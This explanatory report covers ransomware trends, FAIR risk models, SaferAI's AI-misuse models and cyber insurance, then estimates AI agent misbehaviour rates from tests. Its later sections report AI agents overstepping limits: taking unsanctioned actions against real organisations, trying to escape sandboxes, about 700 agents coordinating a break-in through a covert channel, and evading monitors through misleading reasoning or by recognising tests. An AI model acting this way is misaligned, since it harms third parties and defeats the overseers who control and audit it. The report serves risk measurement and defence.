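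Even the 2% fall is uncertain. FinCEN stopped collecting reports on 1 February 2025, so banks had little time to report the incidents of late 2024. Nearly all its reports also concern victims who paid. If the worldwide share of victims who paid, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024, applies to the US, the 1,512 incidents in 2023 would represent about 2,090 attacks and the 1,476 in 2024 about 2,310, a rise of about 10%.

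Affiliates, who carried out the attacks, could join another group. The market split into as many as 85 groups in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. It then started to concentrate again, and four groups together claimed 41% of all victims in the first quarter of 2026, by the count of Check Point Research, part of a security company. One of the four was LockBit, which the police had weakened for up to two years.

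The 50% rise in claimed attacks in 2025 comes from the gangs' own websites, where they name victims to press them to pay. A gang has no reason to name a victim who has paid, so the lists grow when fewer victims pay. The share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8% in a year, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If gangs named every victim who refused and nobody else, that fall would have nearly doubled the lists with no extra attacks. A rise of only 50% would then mean that attacks fell by about a quarter. Gangs don't follow that rule strictly, and some add false or old victims to look active after a police operation, so the count of claimed attacks alone can't establish whether attacks rose or fell.

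### Insurance and the size of ransoms

A gang that finds an insurance policy on a victim's network learns how much the insurer might pay, and could raise its demand. The evidence that gangs do this is thin. *Ransomware* (2022), a paper on attacks against Windows networks, cites a figure that insurers reimbursed 94% of the organisations that paid a ransom, but does not compare them with uninsured victims. If 47% of companies had cyber insurance, as among one large broker's clients in 2020, the 94% figure would mean that insured companies were about 18 times as likely as uninsured ones to have paid a ransom. Insurance is very unlikely to have such a large effect, so the figure probably comes from a group of mostly insured companies.

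*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021), a game-theoretic analysis, argues that insurance leaves criminals' incentive intact because they still get their money. This is a reason to doubt that insurance reduces attacks, but it does not measure what insured victims pay.

A useful test of how insurance affects ransoms would compare insured and uninsured victims of similar size, attacked by the same groups in the same year. Large companies buy more insurance and can afford larger ransoms, so a simple comparison would overstate any effect of insurance in raising ransoms. Insurers may also supply negotiators who reduce the ransom. Total figures suggest that insurance is not the main influence on whether victims pay, since the number of US cyber policies grew by 12% between 2022 and 2024 while the worldwide share of victims who paid fell. Insurance could still affect how much they pay.

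### Consequences for a yearly estimate

A sharp drop that lasts a few weeks makes little difference over a year. The FBI's December 2018 operation cut attacks by 32% for 10 weeks, which removed 3.2 weeks' worth of attacks, or about 6% of a year's total. A 16% drop for six weeks would remove less than 2%. The underlying trend mattered much more. In Collier and colleagues' model, attacks grow by about 1% a week, or 68% a year.

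Estimating attack rates from short records is riskier. The five dips in the data lasted 37 weeks in total, roughly a quarter of the period, so a company that measured its attack rate in a single month would have had about a one in four chance of picking a month when attacks were 20% to 40% below normal.

The yearly changes in US ransomware incidents were −14%, +25% and −2%. If the payroll company's rate of 0.2 losses a year changed by similar amounts, it would be between about 0.17 and 0.25 the following year. The experts' range for that rate was 0.034 to 0.49, so not knowing its own rate is a bigger problem for the company than yearly changes in the national total. However, the national total does not show changes for individual targets, such as the Dutch networks that faced more than twice the usual number of attacks for a month.

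The 80% threshold depends on the kind of attacker. Few vDOS customers changed how they paid, and people like them might well give up when a control gets in their way. Ransomware affiliates, who make their living from attacks, seem to have carried on under other names. The company should therefore be much more cautious about assuming that a control deters professionals. Both inferences are indirect, because none of these studies followed attackers choosing between two ways into the same company.

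Displacement can also raise the rate for a company that has changed nothing. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on 100 similar companies, ten each. If 50 companies improve their defences and all the attempts on them move to the other 50, those 50 will face 20 each. If only a quarter of those attempts move and the rest stop, they will face 12.5 each. An insurer covering all 100 companies would see no change in the total in the first case and a 37.5% fall in the second. A company that had done nothing would see its own rate rise in both cases, and could not have predicted the rise from its past records.

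## Models of AI risk built on the cyber method

Attack rates can also rise because attackers get better tools. Several groups have tried to estimate how much artificial intelligence adds to cyber risk by multiplying frequency by cost, as FAIR does. The most detailed models cover attacks by people who use AI. The FAIR Institute and insurers have also begun to consider AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own with access to other software, and the harm an agent might do without an attacker directing it.

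### Nine models of human attackers

The largest attempt comes mainly from the research group SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the worldwide cost of one kind of attack into four factors:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

The first two factors together correspond to FAIR's threat event frequency, and the third corresponds to susceptibility, but the total covers all victims instead of one company.

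The method has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, build a model of each one, and estimate the factors in each model for attackers who get no real help from AI. They then choose tests that measure what an AI system can do, ask experts how each factor would change as the test results improve, and combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Email fraud that redirects invoice payments | Small firms, regional banks |
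| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for login details to sell | Small and medium firms |
| Ten-person gang | Denial of service | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| Ten-person gang | Ransomware | Small and medium firms |
| Ten-person gang | Ransomware | Large firms |
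| State-level hackers | Sabotage | Regional electricity company |
| State-level hackers | Sabotage | Major electricity company |
| Top state hackers | Espionage | Defence, government, communications |

In all nine models, a person or group decides to attack and AI only helps. The modellers assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's capabilities, because people still find ways round developers' safeguards. Seven of the nine models show more risk with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, but this is weak evidence about cyber attacks in general, because the modellers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference.

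### The ransomware model

To model ransomware attacks on small and medium firms, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide and narrow them by skill, usual victims and method to 10 gangs, with a range of 1 to 40.

The modellers estimate each gang's annual attempts in three ways. A ten-person team has time for about 150 attempts a year. Police and industry records suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year, which means 350 attempts per gang if 10% succeed. A gang that needs one ransom a month to stay motivated would make 400 attempts. They settle on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

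The range is probably too narrow. The model's own chance of success is 6.4%, and using it instead of 10% would raise the second and third figures to about 550 and 625. The records also mostly count attacks per affiliate, which may be one person or a whole gang. If each affiliate were a gang of ten, the second figure would fall from 350 to 35. The same evidence therefore supports estimates from 35 to more than 500 attempts a year.

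To succeed, the gang has to complete nine uncertain steps, and the estimate for each assumes that the previous one worked:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

The first number is the chance of breaking in through a flaw in a system exposed to the internet, and the last is the chance of encrypting the victim's files. Small improvements across the steps compound quickly. If AI raised each probability by a tenth of its value, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise from 6.4% to about 15%.

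Recovery costs the victim about $650,000, and the expected ransom is $165,000, because about 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Multiplying the most likely values gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million of harm a year.

Murray and colleagues check this against the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2024. The ten gangs in their model would collect about $21 million a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 affiliates earned as much as the 100 in these gangs, the total would be about $600 million, not far from the $813 million in Chainalysis's first count. This is a useful check on the product, but it can't confirm the individual factors, because twice as many attempts with half the chance of success would give the same total.

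### From a benchmark score to a number of attackers

The modellers measure AI ability with two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. In October 2025, the best AI systems solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks.

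The experts answer questions such as how many gangs would attempt a particular attack if an AI system could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The ransomware model has ten factors to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert makes 50 judgements. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The nine made their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again.

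This took so long that the modellers used human experts for only one model. For the other eight, they instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model, with the results below. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Factor | No useful AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
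|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% (25% to 90%) | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Chance of overall success | | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Annual harm | | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

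The earlier $102 million does not belong in the last row. The simulated distributions are very lopsided, so the most likely value of a product differs from the product of the most likely values. The similar totals therefore don't mean that AI made no difference.

The most likely harm nearly doubles between the last two columns, but the upper end of the October 2025 range is about 200 times the lower end. Some of that range is hard to believe, because ransoms alone come to $374 million a year at the 95th percentile. That is 46% of the worldwide payments that Chainalysis first counted for 2024, while the scenario should involve about 3% of affiliates. Comparing the simulation with traced payments could have narrowed the range.

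Simulated and human experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Simulated experts are therefore the weakest substitute for human judgement when estimating frequency, and eight of the nine models depend on them.

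The simulated experts also produced two results in which AI reduces risk, for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. One reason they gave was that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The estimates also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean. Under the PERT formula, a range of 1 to 40 gangs with 10 most likely has a mean of 13.5, while a range of 5 to 15 with the same best guess has a mean of 10, so the expected number of attacks would fall by about a quarter.

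Murray and colleagues acknowledge that even the human answers were given without verifiable data connecting a benchmark score to any of the factors. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the skill of deceiving people, yet the email fraud model shows the largest increase in risk from current AI.

### Defenders who do not react

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers improve while defences stay the same, which is the opposite simplification to a fixed attack rate. They expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. This assumption is reasonable for a year or so but much weaker for the last column of the table, which describes AI systems that did not yet exist.

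They also warn that attackers' habits change quickly. The ransomware gang Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them. A gang that skipped encryption would not need the model's last step, so its chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 8% without any help from AI.

The four factors may also affect one another. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong article, someone who builds such models concedes that theirs treat all parameters as independent, although attacks might become more frequent once criminals see that they are profitable. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of doubling the number of attempts and a 50% chance of doubling the harm from each success. The chance that total harm quadruples is 25% if the two are independent and 50% if they always happen together, although average harm rises only from 2.25 to 2.5 times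 the baseline.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a model that can include some of these connections. It also counts people who use AI, and its example is phishing. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. The increase in phishing has four possible levels, whose probabilities can depend on which AI tools criminals can get and how well current filters detect phishing. Better filters could then reduce both the number of attempts and their success rate. Someone still has to supply probabilities for every combination of conditions, which is harder than estimating each factor on its own.

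Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They offer the models as a way to find where experts disagree. Publishing every step of their reasoning helps with this, since readers could not otherwise see the weaknesses in the estimate of attempts. They also say the method does not suit entirely new kinds of attack. If nobody has ever attempted an attack, the baseline is zero attempts a year, and multiplying it cannot give a useful forecast.

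### AI agents in a FAIR analysis

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts. They argue that FAIR and similar frameworks were built for human threats with fairly stable characteristics and do not account for AI systems that attack on their own. Murray also co-wrote the report.

FAIR can model an AI agent as an attacker, but one of the inputs is hard to estimate. An agent with access to a company's payroll system is always in contact with it, so contact frequency needs no estimate. The attack frequency then depends on the probability of action, which FAIR derives from the attacker's motives and most analysts skip. The price of stolen data gives some indication of a thief's motives, but there is no comparable figure for an agent that was given a different task.

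The FAIR Institute nevertheless considers its model easy to adapt to AI. Speakers at its 2023 conference had already run into a problem with defining an event. The institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* leaves open whether each person who reads a chatbot's offensive joke counts as a separate loss event. Depending on the answer, the frequency could be one or a million.

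Lebo, who works for the software company Safe Security, lists five sources of risk in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*: staff who use AI tools without permission, building a model, hosting a model, using a supplier's model, and attackers who use AI. Only the last is an attacker by definition. The playbook's method is to describe the company's situation, define scenarios, quantify them, rank them and decide what to do. The numbers come from the company's data or from its industry.

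The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies the same steps to AI agents and ties frequency to how often the agent acts. In its main example, an agent checks 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. The guide assumes that one check in 200 goes wrong, either because the agent makes something up or because an attacker has hidden instructions in text the agent reads (prompt injection). It concludes that the agent will send 2.5 faulty legal messages a week, each costing $50,000 to $250,000, and puts the annual loss at $6 million to $12 million.

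But 500 × 0.5% is 2.5 a day, or about 912 a year. At the guide's cost per message, the annual loss would be $46 million to $228 million.

The 0.5% also combines two kinds of event that scale differently. If the agent made twice as many checks, it would probably make up twice as many findings, and the company can measure this failure rate by reviewing a sample of emails. The number of prompt injections depends on what attackers decide to do. It would double only if they had planted instructions on the additional pages, and they would plant more once the agent became worth hijacking.

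The guide's best advice removes a way for the attack to succeed, so it does not depend on how often anyone tries. It recommends Meta's rule that an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in any session: read untrusted text, access sensitive systems or data, and change things or contact outsiders. If an agent needs to do all three, a person must approve its actions or there must be some other reliable check.

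The guide also claims that human approval and other controls, costing $80,000, would cut the loss to less than $50,000 a year. At $50,000 or more per message, that allows fewer than one faulty email a year, so the controls would have to stop almost all 912. A reviewer who reads hundreds of mostly correct emails a day is unlikely to be that reliable.

### Whether an agent counts as an attacker

Insurers must define in their contracts some terms that a risk model can leave vague. Most cyber policies pay for losses from a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) reports that insurers are now asking whether an autonomous AI system fits their definition of an attacker. In its example, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through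 the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has suffered a loss, but there may have been no hacker and no initial unauthorised access. The question became urgent after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies during tests.

The answers vary by insurer and policy. The table draws on Reuters and on Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, which describes the research organisation RAND's September 2026 study of US insurance filings.

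| Company | Position on AI losses |
|---|---|
| Verisk (ISO forms) | Offers insurers standard exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI |
| Berkley | Filed an exclusion for nearly every use of AI in some specialty policies |
| Munich Re | Sells cover for AI that underperforms, invents facts, discriminates or infringes rights |
| AXA XL | Sells an addition for firms that build AI, covering poisoned training data and breaches of EU law |
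| Coalition | Covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent payments, including those using deepfakes |
| Armilla, AIUC | Sell separate AI policies |
| QBE | Pays under cyber policies if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident |
| Beazley | Is developing new cover as AI risks emerge |

Sasha Romanosky, who led the earlier study of cyber filings, and Celine Robinson wrote the RAND study. They found that the largest group of insurers is silent on AI losses, neither covering nor excluding them explicitly. This finding is partly an inference, because they identified the silent insurers by elimination. They also have no data on how many insurers have adopted Verisk's exclusions. Under a silent policy, a customer may have a claim for an AI loss but will probably face a dispute over it, and the insurer may be carrying a risk it has not charged for.

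QBE calls AI an amplifier of existing cyber risk. If that is right, an insurer can keep its old categories and raise the frequency or cost within them, much as Murray and colleagues do. This works for a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails, but not for the agent that was given access to fix flaws. Armilla's chief executive told Reuters that cases like this, with no conventional attacker, are harder. His company sells separate policies that would cover them, but the example supports him.

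### Sorting losses before counting them

*AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a September 2026 paper from the catastrophe modeller CyberCube, proposes six categories of AI loss: legal liability from how a model is built or used, wrong output, bad automated decisions, physical damage, attackers who exploit people or machines in new ways, and failures at a shared AI supplier. It classes the first four as new and the last three as extensions of cyber risk or crime, with physical damage in both groups.

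These families group incidents by what went wrong rather than by who did it. Laux and colleagues place the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, in the family of bad automated decisions. That family also includes an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a nonexistent refund. A single frequency for the family would combine hacking with customer service mistakes.

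They argue that a breach is just as real whether someone told the agent to cause it or its safeguards were too weak. The distinction doesn't affect the cost of the claim, but an insurer needs it to estimate frequency, because the number of criminals giving instructions can change independently of the agent's behavior, which can change with a new version.

Insurers also know little about how exposed their customers are. Laux and colleagues point out that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily what for. A company that uses it to draft letters and one that lets it make payments would look alike. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date. This lack of knowledge also weakens sub-limits on losses from a shared supplier.

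### Cover without a claims record

Insurers and modellers of AI risk have borrowed methods from cyber risk, such as separating frequency from cost, defining narrow scenarios, and using sub-limits and exclusions. But Reuters reports that there is relatively little historical claims data on AI-driven losses, and RAND found no separate AI policies in the regulated US market's filings.

Existing public records give insurers little help in estimating how often a customer's AI agent will damage the customer's own systems, because they mostly count other events. Of 713 generative AI incidents in a database that RAND examined, 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes, which are typically the work of people using AI. Of 249 lawsuits, 60% concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Like the breach lists, these databases also lack a count of the companies at risk.

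New policies will produce evidence slowly. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies for AI agents and receives no claims in the first year. If the true rate were 0.3% per policy, there would be no claims in 5% of years, so the insurer couldn't rule out a rate higher than the 0.20% in the old cyber filing. The evidence is weaker if most customers use the same AI model, because a single flaw could then affect all of them at once. By the second year, many customers would also have switched to a newer version, and the first year's record might not apply to it.

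*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. It proposes eight components, including shared incident data, catastrophe models, safety standards and continuous monitoring of customers. One precedent it cites is the Closed Claims Project, which collects settled malpractice claims against anaesthetists to find out what went wrong. Pooling claims would give insurers a larger sample each year, which matters because the technology changes so fast. Pooling would not remove the dependence on a few AI suppliers, which GovAI names as a threat to insurability.

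For the worst cases, such as an AI system that escapes human control, GovAI suggests a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules or government backstops. A government can promise to pay without calculating a premium. Investors in a catastrophe bond would want to know the probability of losing their money, but they would have no more claims data than the insurer.

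## Tests and incidents as a source of rates for AI misbehaviour

Insurers may wait years for enough claims on AI agents to estimate a rate, but developers can test an agent before anyone uses it. They can give it the same task thousands of times and count how often it breaks its instructions, which isn't possible with human attackers. To turn that count into a yearly rate, an analyst has to work out which of FAIR's factors it measures.

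### FAIR's factors for an AI agent

An AI agent misbehaves deliberately if it takes an action outside its instructions because the action helps it finish its task. An agent that deletes the wrong file because it misread the file name has made a mistake instead.

| FAIR factor | Meaning for an AI agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | Tasks in which a forbidden action is possible and would help | 2% of 1,000,000 tasks, or 20,000 a year |
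| Probability of action | The agent's propensity, meaning the share of these opportunities it acts on | 0.1% |
| Threat event frequency | Attempts | 20 a year |
| Susceptibility | The chance that safeguards fail to stop an attempt | 5% |
| Loss event frequency | Attempts that cause a loss | 1 a year |

Counting opportunities task by task gives the analyst a contact frequency even for an agent with constant access to the payroll system, although someone has to judge what counts as an opportunity.

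Each factor needs its own evidence. The company could estimate the 2% by reading a sample of task records, the 0.1% by running tests, and the 5% by planting simulated attempts and seeing how many its monitoring misses. If all three estimates are half the true values, the company will have eight losses a year instead of one.

### How many clean tests a low rate requires

If an agent has propensity p and a tester gives it n independent opportunities, the chance that it acts on none of them is (1 − p)^n. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any propensity that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

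(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the propensity is below 0.1%, the tester needs 3 / 0.001, or 3,000 clean opportunities. With only 300, the limit is 1%, which would allow ten losses a year in the example. A single failure raises the requirement for 0.1% from 3,000 opportunities to about 4,700.

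These are opportunities, not tasks. If the tester replays ordinary work, and 2% of it offers an opportunity, 3,000 opportunities require 150,000 tasks.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the tester writes 100 scenarios and runs each 30 times. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 3,000 runs provide only about 100 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%. The rule also requires the tester to notice every violation, since a grader that misses half of them doubles the limit. Finally, the agent must behave in tests as it does at work. If it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in all of those, only the other 300 runs would be evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

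### Two counts from the UK AI Security Institute

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a count with a known denominator. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet, aimed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting harm. The table breaks these figures down by model. The number of affected runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was calculated from the other figures.

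| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs. Allowing only for chance, its true rate of misbehaviour under these conditions could be between about 11% and 35%. The five models that never misbehaved averaged about nine runs each, and a model with a true rate as high as 28% could plausibly not misbehave in nine runs. The table therefore does not show that any of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

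AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt left the agent with no apparent solution inside the permitted network. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The counts therefore reflect how likely the agents were to act this way in an unusually tempting situation, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

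AISI also warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so dividing 19 by the 122 runs would give a rate of 0.16, about twice the share of runs affected. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

AISI's September result comes from a simulation. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. The two nonzero percentages would match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs per model. If that was the sample size, GPT-5.5's zero attacks are compatible with a true attack rate of up to 6%, about the same as Sol's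 observed rate.

The classifiers were off again. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

### The same models in a different test

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of internal programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* puts the counts at 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, compared with more than one attack per four runs in AISI's simulation.

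Both results can be correct, because AISI gave the models a hacking task that strongly invited overreach, while OpenAI used ordinary programming tasks, most of which probably offered no reason to misbehave. A company that uses Astra for programming would learn more from OpenAI's figure, and one that uses it to test networks would learn more from AISI's. Neither company could use a single propensity to misbehave for GPT-6 Astra in every scenario.

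If 2% of OpenAI's tasks offered an opportunity, 34 flags would imply a propensity of about 3%, thirty times the figure in the example. But the flags cover more than attacks on other companies, and some of the flagged behaviour would cost a company nothing.

### Incidents without a count of opportunities

Anthropic searched its records for cases like the one AISI found and identified four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

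Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, which involved six runs, or one run in about 23,500. It came across the fourth in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Those four involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, and neither uses the right denominator, which is the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task, an open connection and a reason to use it.

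Anthropic also recreated the conditions in two simulated scenarios. One was a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope, in which Anthropic counted severely harmful actions such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. The other was a set of programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

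| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 had the third-highest rate of the eight in the hacking exercise and the lowest in the sandbox test. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates in the hacking exercise. An automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised those rates. Anthropic also does not know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, occur in ordinary use.

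In FAIR's terms, the contact frequency is missing. At a propensity of 33%, ten such situations a year among a company's million tasks would mean about three attempts, and 1,000 would mean about 330.

### Rerunning an agent with a different defence

Adversarial risk analysis has to model how a criminal would respond to a new control, whereas a developer can directly measure how an AI agent responds to one.

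Anthropic reran one of its incidents, in which Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and changed the information it received. With nothing changed, it acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, mostly browsing and other reading of data, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

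The effect of a control still depends on the model. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, it kept taking offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

Displacement can also be measured within a task. Anthropic used reruns to examine what would have happened if a program had checked the agent's actions and blocked dangerous ones. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Assuming that a block ends the attack would therefore be roughly right for Opus 4.7 but wrong for Mythos 5. There were few reruns, but a developer can do more, whereas a criminologist studying displacement has to wait for the next police operation.

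### Copies that act together

Multiplying 20,000 opportunities by a 0.1% rate of misbehaviour gives the right average even if agents influence one another, provided the rate accounts for that influence. But most of the danger can come from rare cases in which many agents misbehave at once, and the average doesn't show how likely those cases are.

Nearly 700 of about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to AFP's August 2026 account of a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but had found a way to exchange messages. If each had acted independently with a 0.1% chance of taking part, one or two would have joined.

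The 58% rate (700 of 1,200 agents) would measure propensity on a large sample only if each agent had made its choice without knowing what the others were doing. For estimating a yearly rate, the incident is closer to a single event, and the number of agents involved gives little information about how often such events happen.

Suppose the company in the example faces a joint attempt by 700 agents once in 35 years on average. That is still an average of 20 attempts a year and, with 5% getting through, one loss a year. But the company would have a 75% chance of going ten years without any attempt, and when one came, it would cause about 35 losses at once. The figure of 35 assumes that the safeguards work as well against 700 simultaneous attempts as against one, which is unlikely if people have to review the alarms. A Hawkes process could describe how one agent's action prompts others, but a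 single incident is too little data to fit one.

Tests of one agent at a time cannot reveal this behaviour. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, including notes left by other agents, and none of its eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. This suggests that training can greatly change a model's propensity to attack, but the eight production models were Anthropic's, and the agents in the real incident were OpenAI's.

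The factors can also depend on one another. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic later ran a monitor over the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. The same faulty argument that led the agent to act also helped it get past the safeguard. If a company measured its 5% miss rate with planted attempts that lacked such reasoning, and the monitor missed half of the real ones, 20 attempts would cause ten losses rather than one.

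### One rate per version

A developer can rerun a model as often as it likes, but customers will soon be using its successor. A company whose tasks resembled AISI's would have underestimated attempts by a factor of more than four if it had based its estimate on GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3% and then switched to GPT-6 Astra.

Two versions of the same model can differ in ways that tests miss. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks it, and one without. The version without these tasks did slightly worse in Anthropic's evaluations at the time, but within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers the choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

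Susceptibility can change just as suddenly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

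According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it advised organisations to treat cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

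Developers also train against the behaviour they find, which can change its form as well as its frequency. Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol overall, but Socket reports that it received more for searching for credentials. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when instructed to. OpenAI doesn't attribute either finding to training against misbehaviour. If attempts halved while the share that got past the safeguards doubled from 5% to 10%, the company in the example would still have one loss a year.

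Anthropic has added its new scenarios to the standard tests it runs before each release. If similar situations also enter training, a low score may show that the model has learned those situations, and it may be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in others. OpenAI revised its system card for Astra six days after publication, partly to explain which evaluations it had built after training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

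### When a model recognises a test

The rates measured in Anthropic's hacking scenario may be too high. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action, its written reasoning had correctly described the environment as simulated, so the models might have misbehaved less often in a real one. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves better when it recognises a test and the measured rate is therefore too low.

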